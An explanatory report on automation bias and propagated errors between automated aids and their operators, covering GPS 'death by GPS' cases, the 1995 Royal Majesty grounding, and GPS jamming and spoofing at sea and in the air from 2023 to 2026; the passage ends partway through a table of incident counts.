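# How automation errors pass to operators who cannot check them

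## How a machine's mistake becomes the team's mistake

People who work with an automated aid sometimes make mistakes they would not have made alone, because they follow the aid when it is wrong. The aid may be a satellite navigator, a collision alarm, or software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray. Usually a person makes the final decision and is expected to catch the machine's errors, but they can do this only if they have some way to tell that an error has happened.

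Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, describe a driver who followed her navigation device into a swamp. She explained that she had taken the road the device gave her and assumed it was fine because "I don't know the area at all". A driver who doesn't know the area and carries no other map has nothing to compare the route with. The story is one of 158 that the researchers gathered from English-language news reports published since 2010. They could tell whether the driver was local in roughly 100 of these, and 78% of those involved people outside their home region. That share does not measure how dangerous unfamiliar roads are, since people presumably use navigators more when they travel, and newspapers prefer dramatic cases. The problem persists with newer apps. Pujol (2026), in *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*, recounts how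 Google Maps offered motorists returning from Las Vegas in November 2023 a shortcut that was a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologized, and in the summer of 2026 an Arizona sheriff warned drivers about the app again.

### Operators, errors and checks

The driver in these stories is an operator, meaning the person who uses an automated aid and makes or supervises the final decision. Ship's watch officers, radiologists and baggage screeners are operators too. The operator and the machine make up a team, and a team error is a wrong final outcome, whichever of them erred first. The category is deliberately wide. Lin and colleagues also describe a man driving at night whose device directed him to turn right where a freeway on-ramp ran alongside a railroad track. He turned onto the track, and ten kilometers later he had to jump from the car before a train destroyed it. The instruction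 fitted both turnings and he took the wrong one, so it is hard to say whether he or the device failed, but the outcome was still a team error.

A propagated error is a team error that follows a machine error and that the operator would not have made unaided on the same case. The last condition is hard to establish because nobody can watch the same driver reach the same junction for the first time both with and without the device. Researchers have to estimate it, usually by comparing people who had the aid with people who did not.

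A machine's error can affect the outcome in two ways. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong machine advice, as the driver in the swamp did. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, software fails to highlight a target on a radar screen, and an experienced operator who would have spotted it alone overlooks it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, take these terms from studies of aviation monitoring and connect them with reliance and compliance, two terms from research on warnings. Reliance is taking no action when the machine is silent, and compliance is acting when it gives an alarm. Neither is a fault, since an alarm is useless unless operators act on it and are reassured by its silence. Reliance leads to an omission error only when the machine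 should have given an alarm, and compliance leads to a commission error only when the alarm is wrong.

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. The term applies only when the operator has other evidence to weigh. When an operator has none, following the machine may be the most sensible choice, even though any error it makes will go uncorrected.

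Other evidence often exists, but checking a machine's output against it takes time, effort and skill, which together make up the verification cost. A driver might have to pull over to study a paper map, and a radiologist might have to search the whole image a second time. Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon's view that operators know the aid is imperfect but depend on it anyway to save their attention for other work, especially when they are busy. The more common explanation, "complacency", blames the operator, whereas Wickens and Dixon's account treats over-reliance as a trade-off that may be reasonable. Checking is worthwhile when the chance that the output is wrong, multiplied by the harm a check would avert, exceeds the verification cost. A driver who doesn't know how often the device errs on desert tracks cannot work out whether a check is worthwhile.

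A check also has to be independent, meaning that it does not fail for the same reason as the output it tests. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, separate two benefits of a second opinion. Repeating a task catches random slips, since a lapse of attention is unlikely to happen twice in the same place. Catching systematic errors, which recur when the task is repeated, takes a source with different weaknesses, a property they call diversity. If a map app wrongly routes a driver into a swamp, a second phone running the same app will show the same route, but someone who lives nearby will probably know better.

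### Three things that can be unclear

Ambiguous performance means that the operator cannot tell how well the machine is doing. The operator may be unsure whether the machine is working now, how reliable it is on cases like this one, or whether its last output was right. This report separates these three uncertainties as a working distinction for comparing cases from different trades, not as an established classification.

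It is hardest to tell whether an aid is working when it stays silent most of the time. A collision alarm may be silent because it has detected no danger or because its sensor is dead. A status light or a self-test can show which is true, provided the light does not depend on the part that has failed.

A machine that is working properly can still perform poorly on a particular case. Lin and colleagues found missing or incorrect road attributes in 64 incidents, 53% of those whose technical cause they could identify. In 30 of the 64, the attributes were physical characteristics of the road, such as its width or surface. Often the map had the road in the right place but didn't record that it was dirt. Years of good directions on paved streets give a driver little idea of how well the device will work on dirt roads. Published accuracy figures have the same weakness, because an average depends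 on the mix of cases behind it. Strigini and colleagues show this with made-up but realistic numbers for a reader of breast X-rays who works with a detection tool. Together, the reader and tool miss 23.5% of cancers in a trial where a fifth of the cancers are difficult, but 18.9% in ordinary practice, where a tenth are difficult.

An operator who knows that an aid errs on one in ten targets of a given kind still cannot tell from that rate which ones it got wrong. Only evidence about the particular case can show that, and it may arrive late. A driver finds out about an error within the hour, while a radiologist who passes a cancer as harmless may not hear of it for years, if ever.

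### The arithmetic of team failure

Strigini and colleagues give the basic relation between the machine's errors and the team's. They developed it for software that places prompts on breast X-rays, a prompt being a mark that draws the operator's attention to part of an image, but nothing in it is special to medicine:

P(team fails) = P(human fails | machine right) × P(machine right) + P(human fails | machine wrong) × P(machine wrong)

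P means probability, and the upright bar means "given that". Since the operator makes the final decision, the team fails exactly when the operator does, and the equation only sorts those failures by what the machine did. It works for both missed targets and false alarms, with different numbers for each. Tests of detection aids usually cover both by reporting sensitivity (the share of real targets caught) and specificity (the share of harmless cases correctly passed).

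An invented example shows how the terms interact. Suppose an operator working alone misses 20% of targets. With an aid, the operator misses 12% of the targets that the aid gets right and 45% of those it gets wrong. The 45% is worse than the unaided 20% because the operator can take a missing alarm as evidence that nothing is there. Strigini and colleagues warn against assuming that a person with wrong advice performs like a person with no advice, and most of the harm in this example comes from the difference between the two. If the aid errs on 10% of targets, the team misses 0.12 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.153, or 15.3%, so the aid is worth having. If the aid's error rate rises to 30% without the operator noticing, the team misses 0.12 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.219, or 21.9%, which is worse than having no aid.

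| Invented example, per 1,000 targets | No aid | Aid wrong on 10% | Aid wrong on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed where the aid is right | – | 108 of 900 | 84 of 700 |
| Missed where the aid is wrong | – | 45 of 100 | 135 of 300 |
| Missed in total | 200 | 153 | 219 |

The aid stops helping when the team's miss rate reaches the operator's unaided 20%. The operator misses 12% of targets when the aid is right and 45% when it is wrong, so each extra percentage point of machine error adds 0.33 points to the team's miss rate. That rate can rise 8 points from 12% before it reaches 20%, and 8 divided by 0.33 is about 24. An aid that errs on more than about 24% of targets therefore makes this operator miss more targets than they would alone, even though it may still be right about three times in four.

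The machine's quality matters more when the operator fails much more often with a wrong machine output than with a right one. In the made-up breast-screening numbers, the gap between those two failure rates is only 4 percentage points for easy cancers, and cutting the tool's error rate on them tenfold lowers the overall miss rate from 18.9% to 18.7%. For difficult cancers the gap is 50 points, and the same tenfold cut lowers the overall miss rate from 18.9% to 17.1%, even though those cancers are far rarer. No improvement to the machine can bring the team's failure rate below the operator's failure rate when the machine is right, which is 12% in the invented example.

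The harm depends largely on the operator not noticing that the aid's errors have tripled. An operator who noticed would presumably rely on the aid less, or switch it off and go back to missing 20%. But the change can be very hard to see. Strigini and colleagues point out that readers in breast screening may meet too few of the tool's misses to notice if the rate falls, because fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer and the tool misses few of those. The same reasoning applies if the rate rises. If one in every 100 of the invented operator's cases contains a target, an aid with a 10% error rate misses one target in every 1,000 cases. The operator catches 55% of those misses, and so knowingly meets one about every 1,800 cases. At a 30% error rate, it is one about every 600. The operator sees no sign at the time of the other misses, which are the ones that do the harm.

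The example assumes, for simplicity, that an operator working without the aid misses 20% of targets, both among those the aid gets right and among those it gets wrong. In practice, machines and people often fail on the same hard cases, a tendency that statisticians measure as covariance. Under the simplification, an operator alone would have missed 20 of the 100 targets that the aid gets wrong, so at least 25 of the team's 45 misses there are propagated errors. If those targets are hard for everyone and the operator alone would have missed 40 of them, the minimum drops to 5, and the break-even rate of 24% no longer holds. A large gap between 45% and 12% is therefore weak evidence on its own that wrong advice misled anybody. Strigini and colleagues make the same point about their own measure of the gap, which can be large in a group of cases where the machine's output had no effect on the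 reader.

### Detecting, understanding and correcting

The operator's response determines whether a machine error ends up in the 45% or is caught. McBride, Rogers and Fisk, who reviewed the research on how people deal with automation failures, call this work error management and define it as detecting, understanding and correcting errors. The operator has to do all three while there is still time to put the error right.

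Navigation incidents show that the later steps can fail on their own. Lin and colleagues mention a British couple and their children who spent four days stuck on an unsealed road that heavy rain had turned to mud. The family believed the device was offering them a significant shortcut, and a rough road is no warning sign to people who expect a shortcut across country to be rough. Correction can fail even when everyone understands the situation. A Canadian couple who chose their device's "shortest path" option ended up on a little-maintained road in rural Nevada. By the time they knew they were lost, they could not get themselves out. They were there for 49 days, during which the husband died.

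Detection comes before either of these, and it requires a mismatch between the machine's output and some other source of information, which need not be an instrument. Lin and colleagues also mention a driver in Belgium who set out for a nearby train station and arrived in Croatia. That driver missed clues such as the length of the trip and road signs in several languages, so better attention might have helped. But attention would not help a driver on an unknown road with no map, no signs and no memory of the area, because a wrong route on the screen looks just like a right one. She would detect the error only when the car started to sink, too late to correct it easily.

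Making the machine better does not remove the difficulty. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on automated agents, describes an "automation conundrum" in which the human supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as the automation becomes more reliable. The machine makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them may get past the operator. In the invented example, suppose a better aid errs on 5% of targets instead of 10%, but the operator comes to trust it and now misses 90% of the targets it gets wrong. The team still loses 45 of every 1,000 targets to the machine's errors.

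## The grounding of the Royal Majesty, 1995

On the night of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The sea was calm and visibility was at least 10 miles. The ship was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, and its officers believed they were in a marked shipping lane about 17 miles away. The accident injured nobody, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

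Unlike the driver who followed her device into a swamp, the Royal Majesty's officers could have checked their position using a second navigation receiver, radar, a depth sounder and two lookouts. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs how the error still went undetected.

### A silent change of mode

The ship had an integrated bridge system, which gathers readings from many instruments at one console. Its main part was an STN Atlas autopilot, which steered the ship along a programmed track and displayed that track and the nearby buoys as a map over the radar picture. The autopilot took the ship's position from a Raytheon GPS receiver and could correct for wind and current if that position was accurate.

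The Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, at about noon on June 9. The cable to the GPS antenna ran loose over the roof of the bridge, where people occasionally walked, and about 52 minutes into the voyage it separated from the antenna. The investigators never established why. Satellite data returned at 13:09 and stopped for good less than three minutes later. The investigators got these times from an automatic log at the back of the bridge, which took its course and speed from the GPS receiver. After the final loss of data, the log showed a constant speed of 12.7 knots and courses of 197° or 0° until the ship reached Boston, while the ship was steering about 336°.

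Without a satellite signal, the receiver automatically switched to dead reckoning. It estimated the ship's position from the last known one, using speed from the ship's log and heading from the gyrocompass. Raytheon had designed the receiver in the 1980s, before the satellite system was fully operational, and dead reckoning was a reasonable way to cover a short gap in satellite coverage. But the method does not account for drift. An east-northeast wind of about 16 knots, and the current it raised, pushed the ship west-southwest for the whole voyage. The error grew by about half a mile an hour and reached 17 miles after 33 hours.

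This was a hidden mode change, in which the receiver began to work differently while its main output looked the same. The latitude and longitude on its screen kept updating as usual, in the same large digits. The receiver produced four signals of the change, but none alerted an officer.

| Signal from the GPS receiver | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A series of chirps lasting one second in all | They were about as loud as a wristwatch alarm |
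| The letters "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no satellite solution) on the screen, for the rest of the voyage | The officers read the coordinates and did not notice the letters |
| A code in the data that marked the position as invalid | The autopilot did not read the code |
| A switch for an external alarm | The installer had not connected an alarm to it |

According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter issued two months after the accident, the receiver was on a chart table behind a wall, about 15 feet from the console. An officer at the console was unlikely to hear the chirps or see the letters. But the officers went to the chart table every hour to copy the position onto a paper chart. All of them testified that they never saw the letters on this voyage, although they knew what the letters meant.

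In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstruct the voyage from the crew's point of view and distinguish between data that is available and data that is observable. The letters were available for 33 hours, but they were about a sixth of the size of the coordinates, and an officer who checked the screen for a position found one and had no reason to look further. The NTSB suggests that the officers may also have learned to give the letters little attention because the same letters had appeared during earlier, brief interruptions.

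### Why the alarms stayed silent

The autopilot had two alarms for navigation errors, both with a limit of 200 meters. The position-fix alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. This was a real test as long as the receiver had satellites, because the two figures came from different sources. After the switch, both came from the same compass and speed log:

receiver's position = last satellite position + logged travel

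autopilot's estimate = last position accepted from the receiver + logged travel

true position = last satellite position + logged travel + drift

The autopilot compared the GPS receiver's dead-reckoned position with its own. Neither accounted for drift, so the difference between them stayed close to zero whether the ship was 1 mile off course or 17.

The off-track alarm measured how far the GPS position was from the planned track, but the autopilot was steering to keep that same position on the track. The alarm could therefore detect a steering error but not an error in the GPS position.

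The officers had some reason to trust the position-fix alarm. The ship's structure had sometimes blocked the antenna's view of the satellites, which made the position and the radar map jump about for a few minutes and usually set off the alarm. The crew called this "chopping". It became much less common after the cruise line moved the antenna in February 1995, but by then the officers had learned that bad GPS data came with an alarm and an unsteady map. The broken cable produced neither, because the receiver carried on smoothly from its last position. The NTSB calls the crew's habit "primary/backup inversion", a term from Wiener and Curry. The crew relied on the alarm, which was a backup, and stopped looking at the primary indication, the letters on the receiver.

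None of this would have mattered if the autopilot had read the "invalid" code. Raytheon's designers assumed that any device using the data would check for it. STN Atlas's designers assumed that a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions, and that if it had none it would send blanks, stop sending or repeat the same position, any of which would have made their autopilot alert the crew. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to mark a position as dead reckoning. Degani (2003), in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, argues that a connection between two machines should be designed as carefully as a screen, because it too can hide which mode a machine is in.

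The depth alarm was an independent check because a depth sounder measures the water under the hull without satellites, a compass or a speed log. The officers normally set the alarm to sound when there was less than 3 meters of water beneath the keel. After the accident, investigators found it set to 0, as it was in harbors to keep it from sounding continuously. At 3 meters, it would have sounded several times as the ship crossed the shoals, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before the grounding. The officer on watch could also have displayed the depth on the console by pressing a button.

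### Comparing the GPS with itself

The officers did check their position every hour, but mostly against the GPS itself. The master (captain) required them to plot the position by hand on the paper chart. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the pencil marks followed the planned track and agreed with the radar map. The master visited the bridge three times in the last five hours and compared the chart with the map, but both showed positions from the same GPS.

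The Loran-C receiver, close to the GPS receiver, worked out the ship's position independently, from radio stations on land. After the grounding, it showed the true position. The navigator had compared the two receivers at about 12:30 on the first day and found their positions within a mile of each other, which was normal near Bermuda. The cable failed 22 minutes later. For the next couple of hours, the usual disagreement could have hidden the drift, but near the US coast the two positions should have agreed to within about 500 meters.

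The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. This is hard to accept, because Degani puts the ship 14 miles off its route at 17:00 and the NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C was malfunctioning. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The second officer, who had the last watch, said that he considered the Loran-C a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS, so it could help him only if he could tell that the GPS had failed.

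Lützhöft and Dekker defend the officers on this point, arguing that it takes real mental effort to judge the distance between two sets of coordinates without plotting both. That is fair for a small gap, but at this latitude 15 miles to the west is about 20 minutes of longitude, and an officer who read the two screens side by side would probably have noticed. It seems more likely that the officers did not compare the positions, or did so only in passing.

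### The wrong buoy

The BA buoy marked the southern entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, so the crew could use it as an external check on the ship's position. At about 18:45 on June 10, the chief officer saw a radar echo about 7 miles ahead to port. It appeared at the time, bearing and distance he expected for the BA buoy, and it coincided with the buoy's symbol on the radar map. The ship passed the object at about 19:20, at a distance of 1.5 miles. He could not identify it by eye because of the setting sun's glare on the water. The object was probably the AR buoy, which marked a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of the BA buoy. By then the ship was about 15 miles west-southwest of its planned route.

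Radar detects objects without help from GPS, so the echo was independent evidence that something was there, but it did not show which buoy. The chief officer identified the buoy from the map, and the map's position came from the GPS receiver. The map's error almost exactly matched the distance and direction between the two buoys, so the echo from one appeared on the symbol for the other.

How much the match should have reassured the chief officer depends on how much more likely it was with the ship on course than off course. An echo on the symbol was almost certain if the ship was on course and would otherwise have required a coincidence, which he seems not to have considered. Trusting the match would usually have been right, because if the ship had drifted 10 or 20 miles, he would probably have found nothing at the symbol and had a reason to investigate. But the area had other buoys and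 fishing vessels, any of which could give an echo in the expected place.

To identify the buoy, he needed a detail that differed between the two, such as the light, which flashed four times every 20 seconds on the BA buoy and every 2.5 seconds on the AR buoy. Glare hid the buoy, but he could have consulted the Loran-C or told the master that he was not sure. He later explained that the GPS and the radar map had made confirmation seem unnecessary. He had used the GPS data to decide where to look for the buoy, and he then took the same data as a reason to stop looking. Lützhöft and Dekker think he probably believed he had checked the position by two independent means.

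At about 19:30 the master telephoned to ask, for the third time, whether the chief officer had seen the buoy. The chief officer replied that the ship had passed it ten minutes earlier and that he had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he had been unable to see it, and the master did not ask. The chief officer did not discuss it with the second officer either when they changed watch at 20:00.

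The next buoy in the lane, BB, was due at around 21:20. The second officer did not find it by eye or on radar. His failure to find it was independent evidence that the ship was off track, but he discounted it. He testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". He told the master that he had seen the buoy, first when the master telephoned at about 21:45 and again when the master came to the bridge at about 22:00.

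The master sensibly asked for sightings rather than another reading from the screen, but his questions were an independent check only if the officers answered from what they had seen. The second officer answered from the GPS, so the master received the same wrong position again, this time as an eyewitness report. He left the bridge at about 22:10.

### Lights, water and a radio call

The lookouts could see without instruments that the ship was off course. At about 20:30 one of them reported a yellow light to port, and soon afterward both reported several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and too far away to see from there in normal conditions. The lookouts also saw a flashing red light. The nearest one on the chart was the buoy marking Rose and Crown Shoal, where the ship later grounded. A few minutes after the master's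 last visit to the bridge, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, a sign of shallows. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. Nobody told the master about the yellow and red lights, although he came to the bridge shortly after the lookouts saw them.

Lützhöft and Dekker suggest several possible reasons why the second officer discounted the lookouts' reports. He may have thought that lookouts report everything, important or not, and the difference in rank may have made him take them less seriously. The master's visit and a radio call may have distracted him. Above all, he was sure that the ship was in the lane, and he interpreted each report on that assumption.

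At 20:42, fishermen who had noticed a cruise ship in an unusual place tried to reach it by radio in English, though they spoke to each other in Portuguese. One of them gave the ship's position correctly. The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer was listening. It considered his silence reasonable, partly because the call did not sound urgent and partly because the position was about 17 miles from where he believed the ship was. An officer who relied on the GPS to decide whether the call was meant for him would conclude that it was for another ship.

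The easiest way to check the ship's position was to increase the radar's range, which would have taken only a few seconds. The second officer had set his radar to a range of 6 miles, a normal choice near shore because it shows close dangers more clearly. At about 22:20 the ship veered sharply, and the master ran to the bridge. He switched on the second radar, set it to 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered the helmsman to turn hard right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. The second officer had not checked the longer range because he saw almost no chance that the position was wrong.

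### How the blame divides

The NTSB's official probable cause has four parts:

- the watch officers relied too heavily on the bridge system's automation;
- Majesty Cruise Line did not make sure that its officers had enough training in the automation, or in what it meant for managing the people and equipment on the bridge;
- the system had flaws in its design and implementation, and so did the procedures for operating it;
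- the second officer took no corrective action despite several signs that the ship was off course.

The NTSB also named two contributing factors: inadequate international standards for training officers on ships with electronic navigation and integrated bridge systems, and inadequate international standards for designing, installing and testing the bridge systems.

Neither this list nor an analysis of causes can show who was most to blame. In *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident*, Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues (2003) graphed the causes by asking whether each event would have happened without another. The failure to correct the error has three branches in their graph: the depth alarm's setting, the bridge system's internal checks and the crew's own checks. If any of the three had worked, the ship would probably have stayed off the shoal. Since all three failures were necessary for the grounding,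 the graph gives no way to rank them. It is fairer to judge each party by what it could reasonably have known and done.

Most of the blame for the hidden mode change belongs with the equipment and the company. Three watch officers and the master all failed to notice the letters, which suggests a problem with the design or training more than one person's carelessness. The second officer had three weeks of on-the-job training, which also covered his other duties. STN Atlas offered classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line did not buy them and no regulation required it to. The cruise line had also configured the receiver to fall back on dead reckoning, and STN Atlas said it was never told. The NTSB still faulted STN Atlas, which could have programmed its autopilot to read the "invalid" code and had claimed that the autopilot was compatible with the data standard.

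The second officer's conduct on the last watch is harder to excuse. Lützhöft and Dekker complain that the NTSB ends up blaming human shortcomings with the benefit of hindsight. This is truer of parts of the NTSB's analysis than of its probable cause, half of which concerns the company and the equipment. Lützhöft and Dekker explain well why the second officer believed the ship was on course, but they are less convincing about the buoy. They suggest he may have seen no difference between reporting the buoy and reporting that the ship had reached the buoy's position. However, the master's standing orders required him to report a missing navigation mark. If he had answered honestly at 21:45, the master would have had 40 minutes to find the error.

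Better signals might not have been enough. The NTSB concluded that a continuous alarm would have alerted the officers soon after departure, and recommended alarms that sound until someone silences them. The grounding of the ferry Marco Polo off southern Sweden on October 22, 2023, covered in the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's final report, *MARCO POLO* (SHK, 2025), gives some reason for doubt. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) recounts that a GPS receiver lost its signal at about 02:00 and alarms sounded repeatedly over ten minutes. The crew acknowledged them and kept following an electronic chart that was now using dead reckoning. One radar showed the position in a different color with the note "Dead Reckoned". The ferry struck a shoal at 05:13 without the crew realizing it, and ran hard aground 11 minutes later.

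Swedish prosecutors fined the Marco Polo's captain and duty officer for recklessly relying on a faulty GPS, according to Newsday's *Ferry that ran aground off the Swedish coast and leaked oil* (2023). The ship's crew made nearly the same mistake as the Royal Majesty's 28 years later, despite much clearer signals. This weakens any defense of the Royal Majesty's officers that rests only on the small letters and the one-second chirp. It also makes individual carelessness a less satisfying explanation, since the two crews were different.

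## False and lost satellite positions, 2023 to 2026

The Royal Majesty's receiver lost its satellite signals because of a broken cable, but ships and aircraft now lose theirs, or receive false ones, because of deliberate interference. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, Hunt traces the problem to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when drones came into wide use in combat. Armed forces transmit interference mainly to confuse drones and missiles, but civilian receivers nearby pick it up too. Satellite signals are easy to overpower because they are very weak after traveling more than 20,000 kilometers.

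Jamming drowns out the satellites with a stronger radio signal, so the receiver can no longer work out a position. Spoofing imitates the satellites' signals, so the receiver calculates a false position and often a false date and time. IATA, the airlines' trade association, rates spoofing as the greater safety risk in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). Pilots usually notice jamming at once because systems stop working, whereas spoofing can put a false position on the screen without warning. The spoofed receiver detects no loss of signal, so it shows the position as an ordinary satellite fix, without even the small "DR" that appeared on the Royal Majesty.

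OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and others, describes jamming as the usual start of a spoofing encounter, since a receiver that has lost the real satellite signals is more vulnerable to false ones. A crew could therefore think the jamming has ended when spoofing has begun.

Aircraft receivers check satellite signals for errors. They usually receive more satellites than they need, so they can recalculate the position several times, leaving out a different satellite each time. If one calculation fits the data much better than the others, the satellite it left out is probably faulty. As OPSGROUP explains, this works when one satellite is wrong and the rest are right. It cannot detect a transmitter that imitates all the satellites, because the counterfeit signals are consistent with each other.

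The effects can also outlast the false signals. Each satellite broadcasts data about its orbit, which the receiver stores until the data expires. If a spoofer sends false orbits dated a few hours ahead, the receiver may keep them after the aircraft has left the area. The position can look right at first because the spoofer did not imitate the satellites then overhead. As other satellites rise over the next few hours, the receiver applies the false orbits to them and the position gets worse. OPSGROUP presents this as a worst case, but the erratic track of a flight from Delhi to Newark in August 2024 fits this pattern. Only a full reset of the receiver rules out this problem, so a pilot cannot take a normal-looking display as proof that the receiver has recovered.

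### One false position on a ship's bridge

A ship's navigation system sends the GPS receiver's position to the electronic chart, which draws the ship there. It also sends the position to the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) describes how a false position passes through AIS to the screens of nearby ships and tracking services ashore. An officer who doubted the chart could ask the ship's owners to check a tracking website, but the website would show the same false position because it comes from the same receiver.

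On May 10, 2025, the 304-meter container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on its way to Jeddah from Marsa Bashayer, Sudan. Nobody was injured, but the ship was stuck for more than five weeks. The day before the grounding, UK Maritime Trade Operations, which relays warnings to merchant ships, had reported interference in the Red Sea that lasted several hours at a time. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reports that the ship-tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that fake signals had misled the crew about their position. Another company, Windward, had already blamed interference.

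The cause of the *MSC Antonia*'s grounding is still unsettled, and no official investigation appears to have been published. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the shipping company MSC has not publicly confirmed that spoofing was the cause. The companies' conclusions rest on AIS data, which makes it very likely that the ship's receiver was calculating false positions. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) describes large jumps in the ship's reported position before the grounding, including one to a point about 80 kilometers inland. Raymaker and colleagues found that ships in the same place had shown the same straight-line displacements in January 2025, although their data ends three months before the accident.

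AIS data cannot show what the officers were looking at, whether they were using the radar, or whether they knew that the GPS was wrong. They may well have known, since nobody on a ship would believe a position 80 kilometers inland. If so, the spoofing left them without a satellite position near a shoal but did not deceive them, and the grounding would be harder to call a propagated error. A smaller displacement, such as one that kept the ship's symbol in deep water on the chart, could have deceived them.

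Even the location of the grounding was in doubt for a while. Riviera, a shipping news site, cited AIS data that put it about 100 nautical miles from Jeddah. Pole Star said interference had caused a group of AIS positions well to the south, so news reports may have repeated the false position.

### One false position in a cockpit

An airliner's GPS receiver supplies data to at least 16 systems, by OPSGROUP's count. A false position and time can affect them in several ways:

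- The flight management computer uses the position to draw the map and guide the autopilot, which may turn the aircraft off its route.
- The transponder broadcasts the position to air traffic controllers and other aircraft.
- The clock takes the false time and stamps it on text messages to controllers, and some ground systems then reject the messages as too old or as coming from the future.
- The enhanced terrain warning system compares the position and altitude with a stored map of the ground, and some weather radars take their GPS data from this system.

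The flight management computer should be able to fall back on radio beacons, whose locations are in its database. But if it starts from a false position, the beacons the aircraft is receiving seem too far away, and the computer rejects them. Inertial navigation works out a position from the aircraft's own movements and needs no outside signal, but many newer inertial systems use GPS to correct their drift, and the flight management computer usually uses this hybrid position. The pilots may then see a map, a computed position and an inertial position that all agree, while the computer is no longer using the beacons that could have shown they were wrong.

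Agreement between navigation sources is much weaker evidence when they share a receiver than when they are independent. Suppose three sources are each wrong on one flight in 100. If they fail independently, all three are wrong on one flight in a million, and even then they would hardly ever show the same wrong position. If they all take their position from one receiver, all three show the same wrong position on one flight in 100.

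Spoofing often produces visible signs, such as a changed date, a difference between the captain's and first officer's clocks, or an absurd wind reading, but pilots do not always notice them in time. Controllers told OPSGROUP that aircraft leaving Larnaca, Tel Aviv and Beirut regularly flew off their departure routes, sometimes toward restricted areas, and that the crews often did not know. In September 2023 one spoofed aircraft almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance, close to an active missile base.

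### Terrain warnings that pilots stop believing

Airliners have two kinds of terrain warning. The basic kind uses a radio altimeter to measure height above the ground, and spoofing does not affect it. The enhanced kind warns of terrain ahead of the aircraft and relies on GPS altitude. If that altitude is false, the system may calculate that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and issue a "pull up" warning. This can happen at cruising altitude, long after the aircraft has left the spoofed area, and in many cases the warnings have continued until landing.

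In a presentation on interference, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the dilemma pilots face when a false warning sounds. Their two basic principles are to trust their instruments and to follow procedures. They must either ignore the warning or carry out the mandatory escape maneuver, and they cannot mute the spoken warning or turn it down.

Obeying a false terrain warning can be dangerous because the aircraft climbs suddenly, perhaps into the path of another, and at high altitude it can lose speed and approach a stall. One air traffic control center gave OPSGROUP its controllers' reports for the first seven months of 2024. Of the 2,021 reports of jamming or spoofing, 36 involved terrain warnings and 8 involved climbs that the crew had not coordinated with controllers.

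OPSGROUP reports that false warnings are now so common that crews distrust them and react late. It fears that pilots will also take the basic warnings less seriously, although spoofing does not cause those to fail. A pilot at 35,000 feet can safely ignore a terrain warning, because no mountain is that high, but may hear the same warning an hour later while descending through cloud toward an airport among hills, when it could be real. Ron Hay, the president of an international federation of pilots' associations, told Hunt that the real danger was that the warnings were "becoming normalized". The FAA's 2026 guide for pilots, which Hunt quotes, says that trust in these systems is hard to regain once pilots lose it.

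False alarms make pilots less likely to respond to warnings. Spoofing can also stop a real warning from sounding, so pilots who have learned to doubt the alarms have equally good reason not to assume they are safe when none sounds. IATA lists a missing "pull up" call among the possible effects of spoofing. Coen George of the Dutch airline pilots' association, quoted in The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025), considers missing warnings as dangerous as false ones.

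It is unclear how much later pilots now react to a genuine warning, because the evidence is mostly incident reports and opinions. About 70% of the 1,997 crew members who answered OPSGROUP's survey rated their concern about the effect on safety as very high or extreme, but pilots who had experienced spoofing were probably more likely to answer. The survey did not measure how quickly pilots responded to alarms.

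### How often it happens

The published counts measure different things. IATA counts losses of the GPS signal in recorded aircraft data from airlines in its data-exchange program. SkAI Data Services, a Swiss company, estimates the number of affected flights from the positions that aircraft broadcast. The Wall Street Journal (2024) published SkAI's figures for 2024, and Hunt gives a more recent one. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, counts the reports it receives. Raymaker and colleagues searched AIS data from more than 367,000 ships for physically implausible movement, such as a speed above 60 knots or a position more than 5 kilometers from where the ship should have been. They then looked for places where many unrelated ships showed such movement at once.

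| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IATA | GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights | 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024, 57.1 in 2025 (provisional) |
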